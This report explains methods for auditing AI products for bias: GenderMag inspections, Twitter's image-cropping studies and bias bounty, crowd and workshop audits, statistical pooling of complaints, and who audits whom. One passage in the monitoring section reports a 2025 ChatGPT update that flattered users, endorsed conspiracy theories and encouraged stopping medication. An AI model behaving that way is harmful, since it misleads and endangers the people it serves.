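| Gathering information | Reads widely before acting | Reads widely before acting | Follows the first promising lead |
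| Learning new software | Step by step | Tinkers and reflects | Tinkers, sometimes too much |

Risk here includes wasting time on a feature that proves useless. Evaluators can change a persona's age, job, gender and background to suit the product, but not the five styles. They do not need a persona for every mixture of styles, because GenderMag is based on the assumption that a design that suits both Abi and Tim will also suit people whose styles fall between theirs.

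At each step of a task, the evaluators ask:

1. Will Abi have thought of this subgoal as a step towards the overall goal?
2. Will Abi know what to do here, and do it?
3. After doing the right thing, will Abi know that it was right and that it brought the goal closer?

They answer "yes", "no" or "maybe" and give a reason. If the answer is "no" or "maybe" because of one of Abi's styles, they record an inclusivity bug. Then they should repeat the walkthrough as Tim.

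The same research also produced eight principles for a heuristic evaluation, which Oregon State University's *Inclusivity Heuristics* explains through the three personas:

1. Explain the benefits of new and existing features.
2. Explain what the features cost, for example in time and effort.
3. Let users gather as much information as they want, and no more.
4. Keep familiar features available.
5. Let users undo, redo and go back.
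6. Provide an explicit path through the task.
7. Provide ways to try different approaches.
8. Encourage people who tinker to do it mindfully.

Some of these could conflict. Abi wants a fixed sequence of steps, but Pat and Tim find that restrictive. Oregon State's example is a set-up screen that offers a choice of paths, including a "custom" one for people who want to explore.

### Walking through a frost warning

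One of the products in the 2026 field study was an AI tool that warns wine growers about frost. Its chart has one line, labelled "LTE10", for the temperature at which the AI predicts that grapes would suffer 10% losses, and another for the forecast low. A red diamond marks each day when the forecast low is below LTE10.

Suppose Abi manages a small vineyard and has to decide whether to pay for frost protection. The answers below are partly invented, but the team that built the tool found several of the same faults.

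Abi will probably have the right subgoal, which is to find out whether the cold will damage the crop. For the next action, finding a red diamond and reading its date, the answer is "maybe", because the chart does not explain "LTE10" and Abi wants to understand a warning before spending money on it. The team noted that a line labelled LTE10 might confuse Abi when the task concerned LTE50, the temperature for 50% losses. They also thought a user might understand each piece of information without seeing how the pieces fit together.

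If Abi does find the diamond, the answer to the third question is "no". The diamond doesn't show Abi what to do next, and the team noticed that Abi would not know whether the information was about this farm or the area in general.

Tim might have the opposite problem and order expensive protection as soon as he sees a diamond, without noticing that the line marks losses of only 10%. A better design would label the line "10% of crop lost below this temperature" and name the field it applies to. It could link to the rest of the explanation, which Abi could read and Tim could skip.

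AI products raise the further question of what users will do if they don't believe the output. The original GenderMag walkthrough does not cover this, and none of the three teams in the field study considered it in their first five sessions. Some of them then tried a version of GenderMag-for-AI, an adaptation that covers each action twice, once for a persona who believes the AI's last output and once for a persona who doubts it. The frost team realised that a grower who doubted the warning had nothing to click on. "The assumption is that you believe me," one member said. This is a serious omission because a grower who knows that one corner of the vineyard is always colder has good reason to doubt a general prediction.

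### Do the fixes help real users?

Vorvoreanu and colleagues tested GenderMag on Microsoft Academic, a search engine for research papers. Two researchers who had never used the method walked through the search engine's main tasks as Abi and as Tim. They found ten problems, and the team followed up on six. For example, people had trouble noticing that they could filter papers by institution, so the team shortened the list of filters, removed distracting publication counts, and showed which filters were active.

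Twenty academics and graduate students then tried paper prototypes, ten with the original design and ten with the new one. The researchers counted a failure if someone asked for help or spent a minute without working out what to do. Failures fell from 13 to 6. The gender gap disappeared, as women's average fell from 1.7 to 0.6 and men's from 0.8 to 0.6.

This result is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. The averages imply that six women had 10 failures with the original design and five other women had 3 with the new one, so one or two people could account for much of the difference. The only two participants from interaction design were women who used the new version, which probably suited people with their training. The researchers also did not compare GenderMag with other inspection methods, so an ordinary usability review might have led to the same improvements.

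One redesign made it clearer that a citation had been copied, but the same number of people failed with each version because the evaluators had overlooked that the icon for opening the citation box was hard to notice.

The 2026 field study shows what professional teams can do with the method. Three teams with 13 members between them volunteered to evaluate their own products, which were the frost tool, an irrigation planner, and a display explaining how an AI plays a game similar to tic-tac-toe. They found 83 instances of six kinds of fault and devised fixes for 47:

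| What a user might ask | Found | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| What does this output mean? | 27 | 14 |
| Why should I look at this? | 19 | 10 |
| What should I do now? | 12 | 8 |
| How does the input relate to the output? | 9 | 7 |
| Where is the rest of the information? | 9 | 4 |
| What has changed? | 7 | 4 |

Many of the fixes were simple, such as adding a legend or a clearer label, but others took more than one attempt. The irrigation team added a blue rectangle to its graph to show that users could click there, then walked through the new version and decided Abi would not know what the rectangle was for. The team replaced it with a picture of a tap at the point when the field would need water.

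The 83 faults are the teams' predictions, not observed user failures. Researchers joined the sessions to help find the faults. To save time, every team used only Abi, so the study provides little evidence about what Tim would have struggled with.

*Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2024) did test the game team's fixes on users. The researchers gave 34 people with no AI background the original display and 35 the improved one, and asked all 69 to explain and predict the AI's moves. People with the improved display understood the AI's reasoning significantly better, and the gender gap in understanding shrank by 45%. But they were no better at predicting the next move, and the researchers suspect that the fixes made them worse at it. A team that wants people to anticipate an AI's mistakes should test for that directly, because a clearer explanation may not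 be enough.

### Microsoft's guidelines and 16 AI products

GenderMag began as a method for ordinary software. In 2019 Saleema Amershi and colleagues published 18 guidelines for AI products in particular, which Microsoft researchers have since tested:

| When | What the designer should do |
|---|---|
| At the start | Make clear what the system can do, and how well |
| During use | Choose a good moment to act; show relevant information; match social norms; avoid reinforcing unfair stereotypes |
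| When the system is wrong | Make it easy to call up, dismiss and correct; do less when unsure of the user's goal; explain why it acted as it did |
| Over time | Remember recent interactions; learn from the user; change cautiously; invite detailed feedback; show how the user's actions will affect it; offer overall controls; announce changes |

Only the guideline on stereotypes deals directly with bias. Anderson, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans*, asked whether the other guidelines help all users equally. They reanalysed experiments in which people read two descriptions of an office product, such as a presentation coach or an email program, one following a guideline and the other breaking it. The 1,016 participants rated statements such as "I would feel in control" on a seven-point scale and filled in a questionnaire about their problem-solving styles.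 The analysis covered 16 of the guidelines, because the experiments for the other two had not worked as intended.

People generally preferred the products that followed the guidelines. But when the researchers separated the ratings by style, they found 112 disparities, and in 95 of them the people with Abi's style gave the lower rating. Of the 112 disparities, 33 were between cautious and risk-tolerant people. In 4 of these, following the guideline closed the gap. In 16, it improved both groups' ratings but made the gap between them significant. In the remaining 13, there was a gap whether or not the product followed the guideline.

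Some of these changes are smaller than they sound. When a product failed to show relevant information, cautious people rated its usefulness 0.51 points lower than risk-tolerant people did, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the product did show the information, the difference was 0.79 points and statistically significant. The researchers count this as a new gap, although the difference grew by only 0.28 points.

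The count of 112 disparities is also not corrected for multiple testing. With 16 experiments, five styles, ten ratings and two versions of each product, there were 1,600 possible comparisons, about 80 of which would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Chance would not normally put 85% of the disparities in the same direction, but the ratings within each experiment came from the same people, so the 112 disparities are not separate findings.

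The participants also never used the products, so their answers are useful evidence about first impressions but much weaker evidence about who would succeed with the finished software. One such first impression was a participant's worry that a program that showed relevant information was reading their browsing history.

### What inspectors miss

Evaluators often disagree, even about their own products. In *Apply-&lt;x&gt;Mag*, Afroz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) built a tool that uses a language model to check screenshots with GenderMag or a similar method for socioeconomic status. They compared its results with manual inspections of seven products. The human inspectors found 83 faults, of which the tool found 65 and missed 18. The tool also found 32 faults that the products' own teams or instructors accepted when they saw the reports, so the inspectors had missed more than a quarter of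 the 115 accepted faults. People rejected another 4 faults that the tool reported.

This suggests that a team should use both. But agreeing with a fault listed in a report is easier than finding it, and does not prove that a user would have trouble with it. In one case, the tool flagged a course's assignment pages as too long. The instructor disagreed because students had had far more trouble with shorter pages, which an evaluator could not have learned from a list of principles.

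Personas can also encourage stereotypes. A team that imagines Abi as a typical woman may conclude that women are timid and bad with computers, which the data do not support. In the study of 16 products, 51% of women and 34% of men had at least three of Abi's five styles, so the groups overlap heavily. Only 59 of the 518 women had all five, as did 24 men. Women and men did not differ in how they gathered information.

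GenderMag's defenders reply that the method is about styles, and that a persona can be of any gender. Vorvoreanu and colleagues reject separate "pink" and "blue" versions of a product, which would have suited only 3 of their 20 participants. This is a good answer as long as evaluators follow it. They should write that a screen fails cautious users, and should not write that it fails women unless they have tested it with both women and men.

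A bigger weakness for a diversity audit is that the five styles leave out a lot. None of them covers hearing, so a team could take Abi through the whole HireVue interview without noticing the missing subtitles. Researchers have made versions of the method for age, health and socioeconomic status, and automatic checkers can compare a website with accessibility standards, but a company that sells interview software still needs deaf people to try it.

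Inspectors also can't see errors inside the model. The frost chart could be perfectly clear to Abi, Pat and Tim and still give bad predictions for an uncommon grape variety. A clear display might even make this worse, if growers trusted it more. Auditors need to compare the predictions with what happened in the vineyards to find such errors.

The main methods therefore cover different ground:

| | Heuristics and walkthroughs | Group statistics | Bias benchmarks |
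|---|---|---|---|
| **What they take in** | Screens or sketches, a task, and principles or personas | Real or test cases, the system's decisions, and each person's group | A model and a fixed set of questions, such as BBQ |
| **What they can find** | Confusing, missing or risky features, and often the reason they cause trouble | Unequal selection rates or error rates | Stereotyped answers, and changes between versions of a model |
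| **What they cost** | Several evaluators' time; about two hours for a session on one to three tasks | Little computing, but group labels and large enough samples can be hard to get | Little, because a computer can run and score them |
| **What they cannot see** | Error rates inside the model, and how many users will really fail | Why people struggle with a screen, and who gave up before the system recorded them | The finished product's interface, its users and its real decisions |

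The two-hour figure comes from earlier research that Afroz and colleagues cite and covers only one session. A team that repeats the walkthrough as Tim, fixes the faults and checks the new design will need several sessions.

Inspection can start with a sketch, before there is a model to test or any applicants to count. If a walkthrough of the résumé-ranking tool suggests that a recruiter like Tim will stop reading after the first page, the designers can change the page before anyone uses it.

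## Finding harms with testers, users and monitoring

A company can pay deaf people to test its interview software before launch, or it can wait for complaints like D.K.'s. Recruited testers can prevent harm, but they see an early version and usually work through tasks that someone else chose. Users far outnumber testers and bring their own photographs, applications and questions, but they find problems after launch.

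### Why different people notice different failures

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why users may notice harms that developers miss, both taken from earlier research on users who test algorithms themselves. Users draw on their own lives, including their cultural background, and they know the setting in which they use a product. Someone who posts in Arabic will notice when software cuts Arabic text out of a picture, which an engineer who reads only English might never test.

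Much of the evidence comes from case studies of complaints that had already spread widely on social media. These cases show that users can find faults the developer missed, but they leave out faults that few people noticed or shared. They also can't separate the effect of varied backgrounds from the effect of numbers, since a large crowd will find more faults than a small team regardless of who is in it. Comparing a varied team with a uniform one of the same size would provide better evidence.

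Recruited people can help identify possible harms before there is a system to test. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali wrote short stories about biased systems for hiring and medical diagnosis. They asked participants and a language model which harms might follow for different people, such as applicants. Auditors could use the answers to draw up their first list of possible failures, though a harm that people find plausible may not occur.

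### Twitter's image cropping

In January 2018 Twitter began using a machine-learning model to choose which part of a photograph to show in users' timelines. Engineers had trained it on records of where people look first in a picture. The model scored every part of a photograph, and the software centred the preview on the point with the highest score.

Twitter had tested its image-cropping model for bias before release. According to the company's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), staff put two faces in one image, in random order, and recorded which face scored higher. They compared White faces with Black, Indian and Asian ones, and men with women, using 200 trials for each comparison. They found no racial or gender bias and did not publish the test.

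On 18 September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted that Twitter's image-preview software favoured his face over a Black colleague's. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) reports that thousands of people ran their own tests that weekend. In one, the preview of a picture of Barack Obama and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell showed only McConnell. Twitter replied that its testing had found no evidence of bias but that it had "more analysis to do" (Texas Public Radio, 2020).

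A few striking pictures can't establish a pattern, so one user ran 92 trials using a research collection of faces. The system favoured Black faces in that test, perhaps because the photographs had white backgrounds, against which darker skin stands out more.

Twitter researchers Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra then ran a much larger study, *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They joined random pairs of celebrity photographs and ran 10,000 trials for each pair of groups. The shares below come from their paper and Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). The last column divides the less favoured group's share by the other's, like an impact ratio.

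| Comparison | How often the model chose the first group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 58% | 0.72 |
| White and Black people | 54% | 0.85 |
| White and Black women | 57% | 0.75 |
| White and Black men | 52% | 0.92 |
| White women and Black men | 63.5% | 0.57 |

The original test was probably too small. With 200 trials, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. If the model chose White faces 54% of the time, a test of that size would detect the preference only about one time in five. The overall racial gap, which had caused most of the outcry, would also pass the four-fifths rule.

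Small gaps matter more here because the software always centres on the highest score. Even if two people in a popular photograph score almost the same, it crops out the same person every time somebody posts the picture. Yee and colleagues therefore suggest choosing at random among high-scoring points, or letting the user choose. They also doubt that equal percentages would be enough, because people would still have no say in how the software presented them.

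Users had also complained that the software cropped pictures of women to their bodies. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photographs of women and 100 of men, and found that only about three in each hundred were cropped away from the head. In those cases the model had usually picked out something like a number on a sports shirt. Twitter concluded that it had no evidence of a "male gaze".

Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, reached a different conclusion by starting from the users' examples. Many of these were tall, full-length photographs taken at award ceremonies, in front of walls covered in logos. The researchers collected 336 photographs of women in such settings, and Twitter's software cropped 138 of them (41%) in the way users had described. Cropping software from Google and Apple almost always kept the face.

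The two studies largely agree about the cause, since both found that the model tended to select areas with writing and logos. Their results differ because Twitter sampled celebrity photographs in general, while Prabhu and colleagues tested the conditions in which users had reported problems, so the 41% is not an estimate for all photographs on Twitter. But a crop that shows a woman's chest instead of her face harms her just as much if the model selected that area because of a logo.

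In May 2021 Twitter stopped cropping photographs of standard proportions in its iPhone and Android apps. It concluded that "how to crop an image is a decision best made by people". It later stopped cropping on its website too, according to iMore's *Twitter is now showing full-sized images on the web*.

### The bias bounty

Twitter's researchers knew that their study had covered little beyond two races and two genders. Security teams often pay outsiders who report software flaws, a practice called a bug bounty, and Twitter adapted it to look for bias. The company gave entrants the cropping model and its code and invited them to find harms its own staff had missed (Twitter, 2021). The contest ran from 30 July to 6 August 2021 and offered a total of $7,000 in prizes (Tech Brew, 2021).

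First prize went to Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL. He altered faces, compared the model's scores, and found that younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned faces scored higher. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* lists the other winners' findings. The model rarely chose people with white hair, and it favoured English over Arabic in pictures with captions and lighter-skinned emojis over darker ones. One winning team also looked at how it treated disabled people in group photographs.

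The contest is good evidence that outsiders can widen an audit. Twitter's study had not covered age, disability or written language, and some successful entrants had no expertise in machine learning. But the contest also added more people and new methods, so we can't tell how much the entrants' backgrounds contributed.

The entries were hard to check because people disagree about which biases are harmful, whereas a tester can confirm whether a security flaw lets someone in. Twitter's team received about 32 entries, most of them in the last few hours, and had less than 48 hours to grade them before four judges chose the winners. Entries earned points for clearly explaining who would suffer and how, as well as for working code.

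The rules also gave extra points for harms that affected more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, told Tech Brew that this would discourage entrants from studying small groups, such as trans people, who sometimes suffer the worst harms. A company could avoid this by scoring severity separately from the number of people affected, or by reserving a prize for harms to small groups.

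Twitter changed its phone apps before the bounty contest opened, so the contest did not cause the withdrawal. The contest probably mainly benefited other companies that use similar models or the same eye-tracking data.

### Asking a crowd what to investigate

Automated tests can flag more possible biases than anyone has time to investigate. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (November 2026) asked whether a crowd could help choose which ones to investigate. They used a US government survey of how people spend their time to generate everyday decisions, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. GPT-5.4 chose between two actions while playing 20 invented people from each of several groups, which differed by race, gender identity or political ideology.

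The researchers tested 804 combinations of activity and group type and kept 506 cases in which the groups' choices differed significantly. This number is a poor measure of how common such bias is, because the researchers rewrote unsuccessful scenarios up to three times. With four attempts at the 5% level, chance alone could have produced about 150 cases. Two researchers checked for scenarios whose wording gave away the group type, and the team removed 26. It also ran 306 cases on two other models, and the groups came out in the same order in more than 90% of them. These checks suggest that most of the patterns were not chance, but every case was a role-play rather than a product making decisions for real users.

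The team then paid 500 American adults to choose which of two cases more urgently needed review, collecting 8,010 choices in all. On pairs shown repeatedly to measure agreement, participants chose the same case only 52.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Together, however, their choices put 70 cases clearly above or below average, compared with about 17 if the choices had been random. A crowd can therefore produce a rough order of priority even when its members often disagree.

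Participants gave priority to high-stakes decisions and to cases in which everyone in a group made the same choice. The size of the gap mattered only for political ideology. Participants cared least about gender identity. In one case, every non-binary character refused a preprinted name tag and made their own, but the case ranked 276th of 306.

Participants' written explanations suggest that some dismissed a difference because it matched what they already believed about a group. One thought it realistic that women would set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door, while another objected that the model had made women seem fearful. Someone who shares a stereotype may not see it as a fault, so an auditor should ask members of the group concerned and keep their objections even when the majority disagrees.

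### A workshop on search results

In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (April 2026) let participants set the standards themselves, which makes the study a participatory audit. The researchers recruited 21 people through the University of Glasgow for three workshops of two and a half hours. Participants first wrote down what they wanted from search results, then searched Wikipedia with a simple keyword system and with a neural one that takes account of meaning.

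For the query "famous doctor", the neural system scored perfectly on a standard measure of whether relevant results come first, but participants noticed that the doctors were mostly dead, male and European. They also asked where the articles came from and how to report a bad result. When the researchers offered filters to balance the results, one participant compared the filters to putting tape on a problem that had started much earlier.

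The researchers had planted one fault to test how closely participants checked the results. They added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to a biography of Helen Keaney, which raised it from 17th place into the top five for the query "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller. Participants questioned the biography only after repeated prompting. The researchers think they trusted the system too much because they had just seen it do well.

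Only the planted fault had a known right answer. The lead researcher produced the other findings by sorting participants' comments into themes and discussing them with colleagues. Participants also linked biased search engine rankings to political polarisation, but this was their theory and the workshops did not measure it. Seventeen of the 21 participants were under 35 and many were students, so another group might have had different concerns.

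### Watching a system after launch

Once a product has real users, its owner can track results for each group on a dashboard. For the résumé-ranking tool, the dashboard might show each group's monthly selection rate and impact ratio, separately for each job and employer. It should also show how many applicants quit before finishing.

The company should decide in advance what will trigger a new audit. Sensible triggers include a new underlying model, a new type of job, a sharp change in who applies, a ratio below a chosen limit, or a cluster of similar complaints. A simple significance test is a poor trigger if repeated every month, because 12 independent tests at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm about a perfectly fair tool in about 46% of years.

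A dashboard also can't show a harm that nobody thought to measure, or harm to a group the company can't identify. Incident databases may help with the first problem. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and one entry concerns police in New Orleans who used face recognition in breach of a ban. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news stories about AI from around the world. An auditor can search such collections for ways similar products have failed. But they mostly contain newsworthy events involving many different systems, so nobody can use them to work out how often a particular product harms a particular group.

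Social media can quickly expose a fault in a single product. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. As Dai and colleagues point out, the fault affected almost everyone and led to funny or alarming posts. A fault that affects only a few deaf applicants is much less likely to spread.

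Formal complaints systems are less dependent on luck, but many handle each complaint separately. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to the bank concerned, which has to respond. A bank could answer every complaint without anyone noticing that most came from the same group. Officials using VAERS, the US vaccine-reporting system, instead look for side effects that people report unusually often. Dai and colleagues want a similar process for AI that continuously pools reports about one specific system, with an agreed response when a pattern appears.

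### How pooled complaints become evidence

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to decide when a group has made too large a share of the reports. Suppose people over 50 make up 10% of the résumé tool's applicants, which is their base share. If all groups suffered harm and reported it at the same rate, people over 50 would also make about 10% of the reports.

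A higher share could mean that they suffer more harm, or only that they complain more readily:

share of reports ÷ base share = (group's harm rate ÷ average harm rate) × (group's reports per harm ÷ average reports per harm)

The administrator chooses a factor, β, and flags a group only if there is strong evidence that its share of reports exceeds β times its base share. Suppose β is 1.75 and the administrator assumes that no group makes more than 1.25 times the average number of reports per harm. A flagged group's rate of harm must then be at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4, times the average.

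Early reports may give a misleading share by chance, so the administrator also needs a rule for when there are enough. One of the methods in the 2025 paper works like a series of bets against the idea that nothing is wrong. Each group has a score, which starts at 1 and changes with every report:

new score = old score × [1 + λ(x − β × base share)]

Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't. The size of the bet, λ, lies between 0 and 1, and the method adjusts it using earlier reports. For the over-50s, β times the base share is 0.175. If λ stays at 1, each report from someone over 50 multiplies the score by 1.825, and any other report multiplies it by 0.825.

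If the over-50s' true share of reports is 17.5% or less, their score can't grow on average. Ville's inequality, a result in probability theory, limits the chance that it ever reaches 400 to at most 1 in 400. An administrator who watches 20 groups and flags any whose score reaches 400 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever flagging a group wrongly. This way of allowing for the number of groups is a Bonferroni correction. Unlike the monthly test, this method lets the administrator check the scores after every report.

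Suppose 20 of the first 50 complaints come from people over 50. Their score is 1.825²⁰ × 0.825³⁰, or about 520, so the administrator flags them. If only 15 of the 50 came from people over 50, the score would be about 10, which is too low to flag. Their share of complaints would still be three times their base share, but at that rate the administrator would need about 130 complaints to flag them.

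The researchers tried the method on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They used 29 groups based on age and sex, allowed a 10% chance of a false flag, and set β at 2. The method flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Later medical studies confirmed that young men were at highest risk. However, the test used past data, and the researchers already knew which side effect to look for.

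Mortgages were a harder case. Dai and colleagues used real loan refusals from 2019 but had to simulate who would complain. They wanted to find groups in which lenders refused financially healthy applicants unusually often. With β at 1.2 and healthier applicants more likely to report, the method needed 638 reports on average to flag a group, and the first group it flagged had 1.70 times the average risk. With β at 1.8, it needed more than 16,000 reports. They therefore recommend starting with a low β and raising it later.

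Harms to small groups take the longest to detect. If deaf people were 1% of applicants and made 4% of the complaints, the score in the example above would take about 575 reports to reach 400. It would take about 48 for a group that was 10% of applicants and made 40% of the complaints, although both groups' share of complaints is four times their share of applicants. For a group as small as deaf applicants, a company should investigate a single credible complaint without waiting for statistics.

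### Objections to relying on users

Companies benefit from users' unpaid work. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the Twitter team behind the bounty, described the 2020 tests as "essentially getting free labor". The bounty had five cash prizes for about 32 entries, so most entrants were unpaid. The two 2026 studies paid everyone, at roughly $19 an hour for the crowd and £16 an hour for the workshops. Companies could do the same for recruited testers and pay for any report that leads to a fix. Payment matters less for a two-minute complaint form, provided somebody acts on the complaints.

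Volunteers are also unlikely to represent everyone a system affects. One report is enough to reveal a fault such as missing subtitles, but unrepresentative reports can distort priorities and estimates of how common a harm is. If deaf applicants suffer harm at twice the average rate but report each harm half as often, they will complain at the average rate. A lack of complaints from a group is therefore weak evidence that the system isn't harming them. VAERS reduces this problem by requiring manufacturers and health workers to report, and an employer could likewise ask its recruiters to record the problems they see.

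Some reports will be mistaken or dishonest. A higher β allows for a group that makes more false reports than others. In the mortgage simulation, the method still found high-risk groups when the applicants in the worst financial health were the most likely to complain. An organised campaign is more dangerous because the basic method treats reports as independent, so it counts copies of one complaint as separate evidence. The administrator should remove duplicates, check a random sample of reports against the system's records, and treat a flag as a reason to investigate, not as proof of discrimination.

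The most serious objection to pooling reports of harm is that somebody has to be harmed first. Pooling can only limit how many more people are harmed, so it doesn't justify skipping tests that could have found the fault earlier. But a company could start some of the search sooner by holding a bias bounty during a restricted release, while it can still change the product cheaply. Twitter opened its bounty after its model had been cropping photographs for three and a half years.

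## Who audits, and what makes companies act

Twitter's researchers could examine its image-cropping model closely because they worked for the company, and the company could act on their results because it owned the software. Few auditors are in that position. Outside auditors often lack access to the system, and internal auditors may find a fault that their managers decide not to fix.

### Access, independence and money

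| Auditor | Access | Independence from the company | Who pays | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Usually the best, including code, data and staff | Low | The developer | Rare |
| Contracted firm | Whatever the client allows | Limited, since the firm may want more work | The developer or its customer | Only if the client agrees |
| Regulator | Can often demand records | High, but political priorities change | Taxpayers, or fees from industry | Often only when it brings a case |
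| Researchers, journalists and campaigners | Usually what any member of the public can see or test | High | Universities, grants, readers or donors | Usual |

The auditors with the most access are generally the least free to publish. Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed the field for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022). All the internal auditors who replied had the data and technical access they needed, but 58% of contracted auditors and half of independent ones did not. Half of the independent auditors always disclosed their results, while 30% of the internal and contracted auditors did so half the time or less. The survey reached only 12 internal, 16 contracted and 11 independent auditors, so a few different answers would have changed these percentages a lot.

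Secrecy also makes good internal audits hard to trust. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) cites research in which outsiders did not regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely share the results.

A published audit isn't necessarily independent. The hiring-software company pymetrics paid academics to examine its code and test it on deliberately biased data, and the full method and results appeared at a research conference. Many members of that research community objected in an open letter because pymetrics was marketing the work as a "third-party audit" when it had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Publication still let readers check the method and judge the conflict of interest for themselves.

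Regulators can have both access and independence. Bank examiners, for example, can ask a lender for its fairness tests. But they usually keep their findings confidential, and a new government can tell them to look for something else.

Independent auditors may face legal risks. A journalist told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that the biggest barrier was probably the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law. Auditors who collect data automatically often break a website's terms of service, and some courts have treated such breaches as a crime. In 2020 a federal court ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that research into algorithmic discrimination does not violate the act, but the journalist still worried about prosecution. Companies can also shut researchers out without going to court. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political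 advertising on its platform.

### The field in 2022

Costanza-Chock and colleagues found 438 people at 189 organisations who audited AI systems or did closely related work. They interviewed ten leading figures and received 152 replies to their survey, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit.

There was little agreement among auditors on how to do the work, and only 7% used a standard framework and set of tools. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven supplied some documentation and four supplied results. About three-quarters of auditors said they looked at real-world outcomes, but only about half checked whether people had a way to report harm or appeal.

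Four in five auditors had recommended changes that companies did not make. Of 43 auditors asked about unmet needs, 28 lacked a commitment from the company to fix problems by a deadline, and 23 lacked the power to require changes before launch.

Many companies did not want an audit, and the auditors ranked this and cost as their two biggest barriers. Several interviewees blamed lawyers who believed that a company was safer not knowing how much its models discriminated, because it would have to fix any documented problem or defend it in court. The threat of a lawsuit can therefore encourage or discourage testing, depending on whether judges accept ignorance as an excuse.

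The sample was limited mostly to respondents in the United States, Britain and the European Union, and only one auditor replied from each of Africa, Asia and South America. Almost everyone surveyed already worked on audits or campaigned for them, so it is not surprising that 95% wanted the law to require audits. It is more informative that they ranked the accreditation of auditors among the least important of 13 possible reforms, although the researchers recommended considering it.

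These figures are now historical. Birhane and colleagues more recently collected 341 academic audits for their 2024 review, but that is a count of studies, not auditors, so it can't show how much the profession has grown.

### What happened when researchers named companies

In the 2022 survey, 89% of respondents agreed that companies do not act on ethical problems with AI unless they face public pressure. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who runs the audit firm ORCAA, said regulators and lawsuits could also put pressure on companies, but that "right now, we only have reputational risk," and only sometimes.

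These are opinions. Raji and Buolamwini had collected harder evidence in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), a follow-up to Gender Shades, the 2018 test of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Gender Shades had named Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the three companies' updated products, and through products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested. The error rates for darker-skinned women were:

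| | Named in Gender Shades? | 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All five products had error rates of 0.5% or less for lighter-skinned men. The companies named in Gender Shades had narrowed a large gap in little more than a year, while Amazon and Kairos still had gaps of over 20 percentage points. Those two companies could also have read Gender Shades and tested their own products for the same fault.

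The main weakness of the comparison is that it lacks 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, so nobody can tell whether they improved more slowly or started from a worse position. It also covers only five companies, which were not randomly assigned to be named or left alone. The result for IBM is especially uncertain because its product made only about 15 fewer mistakes than Kairos's on roughly 270 darker-skinned women, a difference small enough to be chance.

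The named companies may also have improved their products for reasons other than embarrassment. Gender Shades described the fault precisely, including the group it affected and the size of the gap, and the companies' engineers might have fixed it even if the findings had stayed private. The companies knew what kind of photographs to expect in a second test, so their products may have improved more on portraits of politicians than on pictures from ordinary life.

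Companies' own figures need the same caution. After its update, IBM ran its own test on similar photographs and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while the outside test found 17%. The tests were not identical, so both figures could be correct, but a customer who saw only IBM's would have had too favourable an impression.

Amazon disputed the follow-up audit and did not promise a fix. In June 2020 it suspended police use of its face-recognition product, and IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition. The audits had given campaigners numbers to cite, but it is impossible to say how much they contributed to these decisions, because both announcements came during the protests after a police officer murdered George Floyd.

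This is reasonable evidence that a public, specific and repeatable test can lead companies to fix the fault it measures. It is much weaker evidence about faults that are harder to demonstrate. Anyone could run photographs through these products, but an outsider usually can't submit applications to the résumé-ranking tool and see where they rank.

### Audit washing

Publicity also gives companies a reason to advertise a favourable audit. Audit washing means using a weak or irrelevant audit to give false assurance about a system. The auditors may still have reported honestly, as HireVue's example suggests.

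In January 2021 HireVue announced that ORCAA had audited its hiring assessments. ORCAA had reviewed documents and interviewed people inside and outside the company. HireVue said the audit showed that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the report and found that it covered only ready-made assessments for people applying for jobs straight from college. It did not examine the analysis of candidates' faces, which had attracted much of the criticism and which HireVue was abandoning. According to *Who Audits the Auditors?*, HireVue also put the report behind a non-disclosure agreement, which made its public claims difficult to check.

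ORCAA's work may have been good within its scope, but someone like D.K., an experienced worker seeking promotion three years later, could learn very little from it about her interview. A buyer who hears that a vendor has "passed an audit" should ask which product and version the auditors examined, for which jobs, and for which groups.

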